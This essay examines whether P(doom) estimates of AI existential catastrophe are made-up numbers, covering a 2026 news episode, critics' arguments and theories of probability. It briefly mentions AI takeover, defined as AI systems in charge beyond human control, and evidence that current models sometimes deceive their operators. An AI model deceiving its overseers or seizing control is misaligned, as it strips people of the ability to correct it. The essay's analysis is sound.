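# Are P(doom) estimates made-up numbers? The criticism and its reach into rationalist probability practice

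## What P(doom) means and who quotes it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. AI researchers, company executives and commentators quote figures from almost 0% to above 95% in interviews and posts. For years the term was shorthand on a few online forums and among AI researchers. In September 2026 one such figure became general news, and critics responded that people who quote these numbers are making them up.

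On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News dated his reply to Wednesday in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

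Press accounts soon confused the two men. The original English posts, embedded in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026), clear up most of the confusion. In his much-quoted sentence, Coxon reports what other people believe, with a deadline at the end of the decade and no percentage. Hubinger gave the percentage, with a deadline of about 2036. Coxon gave his own figure two days later, in an interview with the entertainment site TMZ. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out* (2026) paraphrased him as putting the chance of extinction at 10% in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check.

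The Canadian newspaper L'Express credited Coxon with 10% within ten years, which matched his later interview but not the post that started the argument. The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030, combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but wrote "by 2030" a few lines later. Scripps News, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, misreported Hubinger's ">10%" as "under 10%".

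Writing 2030 instead of 2036 can change the estimate substantially. Someone who gives 10% for the whole ten years, but expects most of the danger near the end, might put the chance by 2030 at 2% or less. Hubinger's follow-up post suggests that he does expect the danger to come later. He called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence (AI smarter than the smartest humans) arising once AI systems improve themselves.

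His first post drew more than 10 million views, according to a BBC count reported in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* (2026). Objections followed within days. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold asked AI company staff to warn people without inventing a probability. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of 23 September, wondered whether trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to start the serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

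### From a forum comment to a headline

The term P(doom) predates the current wave of AI. L'Express, relaying a 2023 New York Times article, traces it to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer was Tim Tyler, who used it in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum that dates from the same year (Gwern 2025, *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*). Tyler was a sceptic. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and pointed out that the world had survived for thousands of years. He also suspected that some of those raising the alarm wanted attention or a heroic role, so the criticism that P(doom) estimates are a performance dates back to the term's origin.

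The rationalists are a community that grew up around the forum LessWrong, the earlier blog Overcoming Bias and the later blog Slate Star Codex. The community encourages its members to state beliefs as probabilities, arguing that a number is easier to compare and correct than a word like "likely". Its best-known writer on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom L'Express credits with making P(doom) popular. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, is a fairly typical rationalist. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), he recounts stumbling on Overcoming Bias at college and being converted by Yudkowsky's writing. He asks his guests "What's your P(Doom)?" as a regular segment. When the economist Noah Smith returned to the show with a much higher figure than before, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira congratulated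 him, because rationalists like to celebrate people who change their minds.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke in its early years. It stopped being one in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google and warned about the technology. By December the New York Times was calling P(doom) a "morbid new statistic" that was sweeping Silicon Valley.

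### Figures in circulation

Lists of P(doom) estimates usually give a name and a percentage. The table below adds the date and, where available, the wording, because the wording often changes what the percentage means. The newest entry comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency and a co-inventor of the training method behind ChatGPT. He gave the estimate in a series of public lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

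| Speaker | Date | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | above 0% | "Big enough to take seriously" |
| The engineer known as 15, founder of 15.ai | September 2026 | below 1% | "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI) < 1%" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10% | "not unreasonable", as Harford quotes him |
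| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | 10% | TMZ's paraphrase: extinction in the next ten years, if companies don't get things in check |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | ">10% within the next decade" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | about 50% | "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover", if developers build AI as fast as they can |
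| Eliezer Yudkowsky | in a list of September 2026 | above 95% | Shendruk prints the figure alone |

Altman gave a phrase, which list-makers turned into ">0%", a figure compatible with every other row in the table. Hinton's "not unreasonable" also falls short of a forecast, and he added in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The rows also give probabilities of different outcomes. Amodei's "really, really badly" need not involve anyone dying, while 15's figure covers only extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to use the third column to rank the nine speakers from optimist to pessimist, although most readers take such a list that way.

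### What a bare figure leaves open

One of the more effective criticisms of the term came from the community that produced it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, Isaac King (2024) argued that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term. His first complaint was that it is ambiguous. P(doom) might mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. It might also mean the probability that we die shortly after somebody builds either artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever intellectual work a person can) or superintelligence. He estimated that there were about ten other readings.

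The least settled part of P(doom)'s definition is which outcome counts as doom. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* illustrated the resulting confusion with an invented conversation. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans lose control of their future but may well survive. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he thinks AI is worth it. The two agree almost exactly on what will happen and disagree completely on whether it is acceptable, but someone who heard only their numbers would conclude the opposite.

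The same problem arises with real estimates. In 2023 Christiano published two figures that could each be quoted as his P(doom): roughly 20% for an AI takeover, and roughly 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge, as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual facing the US military. He thinks many people would quite likely die in a takeover, but he would consider it a terrible outcome even if they didn't.

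The deadline can change a figure just as much. In Shapira's interview *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the science educator Justin Helps gives 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. The two figures are consistent because he thinks AI that could threaten humanity is probably a long way off, but that once it could kill us, it very likely would. He puts that last probability at "more like 95%", so any of three numbers could appear in a headline as his P(doom).

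A further choice is whether to take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. Suppose a person believes there is a 50% chance that somebody builds advanced AI by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. The rule for combining the two beliefs is:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built)

If we ignore the risk without advanced AI, the second product is zero, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This person could sincerely quote either 20%, the risk if advanced AI is built, or 10%, the overall risk. If the deadline is 2100 and the chance that somebody builds it by then is 90%, the same 20% risk gives an overall figure of 18%.

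People with different views can also give the same figure. A second person might be certain that advanced AI will exist by 2050 and give it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both people could then say "10%" while disagreeing about how likely the technology is and how dangerous it is. If advanced AI did appear, the first person would double their figure and the second would leave theirs unchanged.

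Christiano gave both kinds of number. The coin flip is conditional because it assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In an interview the same month, he also estimated when superintelligence might arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reproduces the interviewer's summary of that estimate, which is a one in three chance, on the current trajectory, that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year. Christiano did not multiply the two figures to get a one in six chance of takeover by late 2027, and doing so would be a mistake, because he put no one-year limit on the coin flip and expects development to go more slowly than it assumes.

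Estimates also differ in whether they already allow for people acting on the danger. Coxon's 10%, in TMZ's paraphrase, holds if companies fail to get a grip. 15's figure is below 1% *because* he expects humanity always to find ways to intervene. The two might disagree about the technology much less than their numbers imply. In the worked example, the person's 20% could be an average of 30% if governments do nothing and 10% if they regulate strictly, with each equally likely. The person could then also sincerely answer "30%", and "10%" could mean either the overall risk or the risk from advanced AI under strict regulation.

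Even a speaker who specifies all this can have two numbers. Hinton said in 2024 that he put the risk above 50% based on his own impression of the arguments, but lowered it to 10–20% after taking into account what other informed people think. He would presumably act on the lower figure.

### Credence, reference class, base rate and calibration

Even when a speaker has specified the outcome, the deadline and the conditions, P(doom) is still a credence, or subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who looks at a grey sky and thinks there is a 70% chance of rain before lunch has a credence of 70%, even if they have never counted wet mornings. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* also describes the term this way. A P(doom) of 20% doesn't mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases.

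A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. A couple wondering whether their new kitchen will be finished on time might look at their builder's last ten jobs, or at every kitchen their neighbours have had installed. Both are reasonable reference classes, but they may give different answers. Christiano told his audience that he knows of no reference class that would identify an AI takeover as a 10% event or a 50% one, and that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

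The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within the reference class. A commuter whose train ran late on 6 of the last 60 mornings has a base rate of 10%. One of the earliest base rates came from the London merchant John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. The Cosmos Institute points out that anyone could check his figure by repeating the calculation with the same records.

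Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 20 of them, and poorly calibrated if it rains on 50. A single day is little evidence either way, since good and poor forecasters would both usually see a dry day after a 20% forecast.

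## What critics mean by a made-up number

People who call a P(doom) figure made up can mean at least five different things. Critics often make several of these charges together, and defenders then answer whichever one is easiest. They are separate charges, because each can be true of a number when the other four are false:

1. The number has no meaning. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 1 to 10. A 7 isn't the probability of anything, and a customer who takes it for a 70% chance of repaying the loan has misread it. But the bank built its scale from thousands of old loans, and it has checked that people with a 7 default less often than people with a 4. Whole numbers from 1 to 10 don't suggest much exactness either, and a regulator could sensibly write lending rules around them.
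2. No data or reasoning justifies the number. An experienced nurse says there is a one in three chance that a patient will get worse overnight, but she can't say why. Her hospital has a record of her last 500 hunches, which are well calibrated. It therefore has good reason to let her decide when to call a doctor, even though nobody can give a reason for the "one in three".
3. Nobody can check the skill of the person who produced it. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere alight. None of them had a record of forecasting such things. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. The first test went ahead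 three years later on the strength of the physics.
4. It looks more exact than it is. A weather service with enough data to say "about 30%" announces a 31.7% chance of rain. A council can still plan a street fair around the forecast if it ignores the last two digits.
5. It should not guide public policy. Harford retells a story about strategists at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figure might have been perfectly accurate, but what they needed to know was whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. A government could make the same mistake with an accurate forecast of how many chips AI companies will buy.

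The charge that P(doom) figures are meaningless is the hardest to separate from the others. The bank's score at least ranks the applicants, but nobody could justify or check a number that meant nothing at all. If critics could show that the figures are meaningless in that sense, they would need no other argument.

False exactness, though, can affect a careful calculation as easily as a hunch. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues modelled population growth and calculated that humanity would crush itself to death on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna, according to the Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Von Foerster had data, a model and a prediction that anyone could check, but these did not justify naming an exact day.

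### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the most careful version of the criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They make four of the five charges but reject the claim that the numbers are meaningless. They begin by supposing that they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and point out that readers would ask for evidence. They argue that a probability has no authority of its own, but that we tend to trust a percentage more than a plain statement because most of the probabilities we meet come from a sound method.

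Their argument has six steps:

1. A government should act on a probability of catastrophe only if the forecaster can justify it to a sceptic.
2. A forecaster can do this in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the number from a model that both of them trust, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement because of their record.
3. No past cases are similar enough to an AI catastrophe.
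4. Nobody has a trusted model of how an AI catastrophe would come about.
5. Nobody has a record that demonstrates skill at forecasting one.
6. So nobody can justify a P(doom) figure to a sceptic, and the figures are too unreliable to guide policy.

The first premise comes from a view about political legitimacy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It doesn't apply to everyone who gives odds. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby, for example, owes nobody an explanation, because people are free to ignore the tip.

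Car insurers use the first of the three methods when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says he has exactly a two in three chance of catching a burglar. He has worked out that the burglar is searching a set of six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, so he can calculate the odds without data on past burglaries.

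Asteroid forecasters combine past observations with physical theory. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, researchers have tried assuming, for example, that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the asteroid physics, and it doesn't address whether anyone would lose control of the system.

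The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, where the forecaster in effect asks to be trusted because earlier forecasts turned out well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in geopolitics, where forecasters have long records, but not for AI catastrophe, partly because they calculate that habitually exaggerating very small risks would barely affect a forecaster's score.

The premises support only part of the conclusion. If they are all true, nobody can *show* that a P(doom) figure is reliable, but it might still be reliable, as the nurse's hunches were before the hospital started keeping records. That possibility matters a good deal to someone who only wants to know how worried to be, but hardly at all to a government, which, by the first premise, needs a justification it can present to the public.

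The list of three methods also applies better to exact figures than to rough ones. A sceptic might raise a very low estimate after seeing evidence that current models sometimes deceive their operators, but that evidence wouldn't show whether the new estimate should be 2% or 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately place the burden of proof on people who give high estimates, because such estimates are used to argue for restrictions on AI. A reader objected in the comments that the same uncertainty applies to the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. The reader is right that this claim needs support too. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for it in a later essay, and a sceptic could ask which of their three methods they had used to reach it.

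### The limits they set

The authors' position is milder than one of the essay's headings, which describes subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They largely agree with Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They describe their objection as empirical, meaning that the present figures lack justification, though in theory that could change. They don't object to academics forecasting AI risk, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they oppose using these figures in public policy.

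They republished the essay in autumn 2026, after Hubinger's post, with an introduction that states the limits of their criticism more plainly. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. They do not hope to stop safety advocates from quoting probabilities. They want people who hear the numbers, especially policymakers, to realise that no validated model or method produced them.

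They would also like to see more forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those. But even a good milestone forecast may be of little use to a government. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but they thought the question's definition of intelligence, which was based on performance in graduate exams, was too watered down to mean much for policy.

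Their complaint about false exactness is less convincing. They describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. They conclude that experts are translating vague fears into pseudo-precise numbers, which policymakers translate back into vague fears. But the experts could see that something was wrong only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she meant a risk of about one in seven.

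The charge also fits some figures much better than others. Hubinger (">10%") and Hinton ("10–20%") don't claim much precision. A group of nine forecasters claimed more in 2023 when, according to The Irish Times, they gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. It is hard to see what could justify the half percentage point in a 177-year forecast.

### Which critics make which charge

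The Cosmos Institute comes closest to calling the numbers meaningless. Its essay takes its title from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who dismissed a paper as "not even wrong" because nobody could have proved its central claim false. Someone whose P(doom) is 30% can say they gave a good outcome a 70% chance if AI turns out well, and can say they warned us if it turns out badly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious arguments.

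A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is also compatible with both outcomes, but nobody calls it meaningless, because we can judge the forecaster over many days. The 30% example therefore shows that nobody can check a P(doom) forecaster's skill, not that the estimate is meaningless. The Cosmos Institute partly accepts this, since it calls subjective probability useful and trusts a well-calibrated forecaster's 17% estimate for a ceasefire.

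Its essay is stronger on justification. It compares AI researchers to a roomful of cardiologists who have the same training and are looking at the same scans, but disagree about whether a patient's chance of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. We would conclude that some of the cardiologists had no idea what they were doing, and AI researchers' estimates of doom vary about as much. This is a good reason not to trust a researcher picked at random, because whatever happens, many of them will have been badly wrong. But the cardiologists are all answering one question from the same evidence, while some of the spread in P(doom) exists because people have different outcomes, deadlines and conditions in mind.

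The Cosmos Institute also points out that AI researchers have no model that converts what they can measure into a probability of extinction. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists put hospitalisation rates and case severity into models, then compared the results with actual deaths. AI researchers have comparable measurements, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, but the probability of extinction would also depend on how well those techniques work on future systems and on what governments do.

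Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, makes the same charge less politely. He says that AI developers have "no ability or framework" for assigning such probabilities and compares their discussions to late-night talk in a student dorm. He agrees with the AI critic Gary Marcus that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. That point deserves more attention than the mockery because we can test it by asking the insiders about biology. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that an AI's attempt to build a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed, since one misplaced step ruins the assembly. Marshall concedes that extinction may be "a very real risk", but he would rather people discussed disasters they can picture, such as a rogue AI seizing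 the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest.

Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips for training AI models, as saying that Hinton's 10% is "not grounded on science" and that such predictions are hurtful because they may put young people off college. Huang also called the doomers' track record "literally horrible". This is a different complaint from saying that their skill can't be measured, since it implies that their record can be checked and that they have failed. According to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang has also said that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. The early deadline makes a low figure easier to defend, but he still needs to justify it. Hinton replied that Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the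 risks of a technology that has never existed.

Hinton applies the same standard to himself. He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". He called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" when asked about it in a BBC Newsnight interview on 9 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he said in the same interview it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. One can consistently admit to guessing and still think some guesses are worse than others. But his reason was that we have never created beings smarter than ourselves and don't know what will happen. This is a reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't explain why 10% is reasonable and 1% is foolish.

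Carissa Véliz and Tim Harford are more interested in how predictions affect people. Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), regards predictions as guesses influenced by our wishes, and she thinks that estimates of AI risk vary so much because "we are clueless". She worries more about power, and told The Irish Times that frightened people may hand it to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Accurate forecasts could have that effect too, so more evidence for the numbers wouldn't remove the problem.

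Harford points out that people make predictions to start a conversation, to get attention or to build a reputation. In an extreme case he takes from Véliz's book, Louis XI of France had decided to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Harford says predictions can also help with decisions, mainly where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather. A forecaster's motives are a good reason to ask how the forecaster arrived at a number, though they can't make the number false.

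### Whether a made-up number is worthless

Even if the critics are right that nothing justifies any P(doom) figure and that nobody can check the people who produce them, the figures could still carry information. A guess carries information if the guesser would probably have said something else had the facts been different.

A hypothetical heating engineer listens to old boilers and guesses which ones will break down over the winter. Of every 100 boilers, 20 fail. She gives an 80% chance of failure to 18 of those 20 and to 24 of the 80 that survive, so the boilers she rates at 80% fail in 18 cases out of 42, or 43% of the time. Her number is made up and nearly twice as high as it should be, but a homeowner who hears it should still raise their own estimate from 20% to 43%. A neighbour who says "80%" about every boiler gives the homeowner no information.

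We can do this calculation for boilers because we find out which ones failed. For P(doom) we can only ask what evidence the speaker has. Hubinger would presumably give a lower figure if his team's alignment work were going much better, so his number is some evidence about the state of that research. It is probably much weaker evidence about how governments would handle an emergency, which he has no obvious advantage in predicting. NDTV Profit reports that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. That admission is more useful to a legislator than the percentage, because a legislator can ask Anthropic to produce the plan.

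Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, which is that nobody has much evidence. They say training demonstrably improves geopolitical forecasts but can't help where there is little useful evidence. They read the forecasters' written reasoning from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the sort of speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer. They concluded that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, the numbers contain very little information.

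Yet they also write that if we trust these estimates at all, we should prefer those of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) to those of AI experts. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. These preferences make sense only if some of the guesses are better than others.

The Cosmos Institute takes the harder line that figures ranging from 0% to 99% are "about as useful as no number at all". But it praises the researchers who bet early on scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve as developers add data and computing power. They held strong views before the evidence came in, and they were right. The institute distinguishes their bets from P(doom) because the bets were testable. That is true, but the test only showed how good their judgement had been. Anyone who listened to them beforehand would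 have benefited from that judgement, though it was hard to know whom to listen to, since other researchers were equally confident about ideas that failed.

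## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

The heating engineer's customers can check her 80% because she gives that figure for dozens of boilers. An AI catastrophe could happen only once, and on one long-established view of probability, a percentage for such an event has no meaning. If that view is right, Hubinger's 10% isn't an estimate of anything, so it can't be too high or too low.

### Probability as a rate

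On the frequency view, a probability is the rate at which something happens in a series of cases. The Victorian logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of male and female births, wrote that "probability is nothing but that proportion", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes him. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who also took this view, held that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", though an insurer can use the death rate in a large group of customers. Anyone who agrees with him must also say that the probability of human extinction has no meaning.

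Defining a probability as the proportion of actual cases makes it as easy to check as Graunt's child mortality figure. But it also implies that a coin nobody ever tosses has no probability of landing heads, and that a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0% or 100%, however fair it is. Likewise, if people built superintelligence only once, P(doom) would be either 0% or 100%, and nobody would know which until afterwards.

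Von Mises avoided this problem by defining probability as the rate in an endless series of trials, but nobody has ever observed such a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by his standard, "probability of death" is also meaningless for a million people or a billion. Taken literally, the definition rules out the insurer's figures as well as Hubinger's.

The choice of reference class causes trouble here too. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia article, is male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. The proportion of people who live to 80 probably differs among those groups, so on the frequency view he has no single probability of reaching that age. Most of us would consider smoking and ignore the vowels, but only because we already have beliefs about what affects lifespan. Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*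 that it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless we appeal to probabilities.

### Probability as a degree of belief

On the subjective view, every probability is a credence. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey and the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti developed this view independently in the 1920s and 1930s.

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, which first appeared in Nature in 2024, the statistician David Spiegelhalter demonstrates the idea with a coin. He asks people for the probability that it will land heads, and they say 50%. Then he tosses it, looks at it, covers it and asks for *their* probability that it's heads. Most people hesitate before they say 50% again. The coin has already landed, so their 50% can only describe what they know. Spiegelhalter, who has looked, would say 0% or 100%. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, to show that even the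 first 50% depended on trusting him.

A question about a single coin toss makes sense without any other tosses. Rationalists understand P(doom) in the same way. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, a rationalist reference page, says that uncertainty is in the mind and explains 50% as a willingness to bet at even odds.

De Finetti used betting to define probability. If a ticket pays 100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and you would buy or sell it at 30, your probability of rain is 30%. More generally, if you would exchange a sum S, paid only if an event happens, for a definite payment of pS, p is your probability of the event. The definition needs no past cases, but it assumes that each person has exactly one such price. Someone who would buy the ticket only below 20 and sell it only above 40 has no single price, and some theorists would describe that person's belief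 with a range.

Betting prices can also reflect things other than belief. A small prize means more to a poor person than to a billionaire, and a large bet that you will sleep well tonight might keep you awake. Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound" but knew it had limits. Later philosophers dealt with some of them by asking what price a person considers fair, whether or not that person would bet.

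### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman has a credence of 20% that a new bridge will open by June and a credence of 70% that it won't. She will sell a ticket that pays 100 if the bridge opens for 20, and another that pays 100 if it doesn't for 70. A buyer who takes both costs her 10, whatever happens:

| | Bridge opens by June | Bridge doesn't open by June |
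|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | +90 | +90 |
| Payment on the winning ticket | −100 | −100 |
| Her result | −10 | −10 |

If her credences were 40% and 70%, she would instead lose by buying both tickets for 110 and collecting 100. She is safe only if the two credences add up to 100%. Ramsey noted that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

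The woman could protect herself by refusing to bet, but Ramsey thought the bets revealed a fault in her beliefs. She would never swap a 100 note for 90, but she accepts 90 for two tickets that together guarantee 100, so her choice depends on how the buyer presents the offer.

The philosopher James Joyce made a similar argument in 1998 that doesn't involve money. One way to measure how far her credences are from the truth is to count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, then add up the squared errors. If the bridge opens, her total is 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13. If it doesn't, her total is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. With credences of 25% and 75%, the totals would have been 1.125 and 0.125, so she would have been closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that, on any reasonable measure of distance, incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens.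 His argument applies to extinction as well as to bridges, because it doesn't require anyone to collect winnings.

But coherence is easy to achieve. A sceptic who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and its absence 99.9% is coherent, and so is a pessimist who gives them 90% and 10%. No bookmaker could exploit either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "permissive epistemology", since you could be certain that a sentence rules the universe and still be coherent.

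New evidence wouldn't necessarily make the sceptic and the pessimist agree. De Finetti's followers require people to update their credences by a fixed rule. Suppose the two see a test result that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Under the rule, the sceptic moves from 0.1% to about 1% and the pessimist from 90% to about 99%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about most of what matters to a government.

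Ramsey wanted a further standard. If someone sees a yellow toadstool and infers that it is unwholesome, he said, their best credence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. We can use this frequency to judge the probability even though it doesn't define it. We have no such frequency for AI catastrophe. The physicist E. T. Jaynes was stricter than de Finetti, holding that two rational people with the same information should ideally arrive at the same probability. If he was right, the sceptic and the pessimist can't both be reasoning well from the same evidence, but we can't tell from his principle alone who has made the mistake.

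### Betting on the end of the world

De Finetti's betting price can't measure how likely a person thinks human extinction is. An ordinary ticket that pays out on extinction is worth nothing to anybody, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. A person who thinks extinction is 90% likely would therefore pay the same for it as a person who thinks it impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain made a bet of this kind during the solar eclipse of August 1999, when he staked money on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds.

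The economist Bryan Caplan gets round this by having the optimist pay first, so the pessimist can use the money even if the world later ends. Caplan (2017) published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky, who received $100 at once and must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

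If Yudkowsky cared equally about a dollar in 2017 and a dollar in 2030, and couldn't borrow elsewhere, taking the money might suggest a high P(doom). He would then expect to gain only if 200 × (1 − p) is less than 100, where p is his probability that the world ends before repayment is due, so p would have to be above 50%.

But most people can borrow elsewhere. If a bank had lent him $100 at 3% above inflation, to repay in one go in 2030, he would owe about $147 in inflation-adjusted dollars. That is less than he would owe on the bet, and he would repay neither if the world ended first. The loan is therefore cheaper whether his P(doom) is 1% or 99%, so accepting the bet is very weak evidence of what his P(doom) is. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%,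 the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's amazing ability to win bets by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet wasn't necessarily a strong statement of what he believed.

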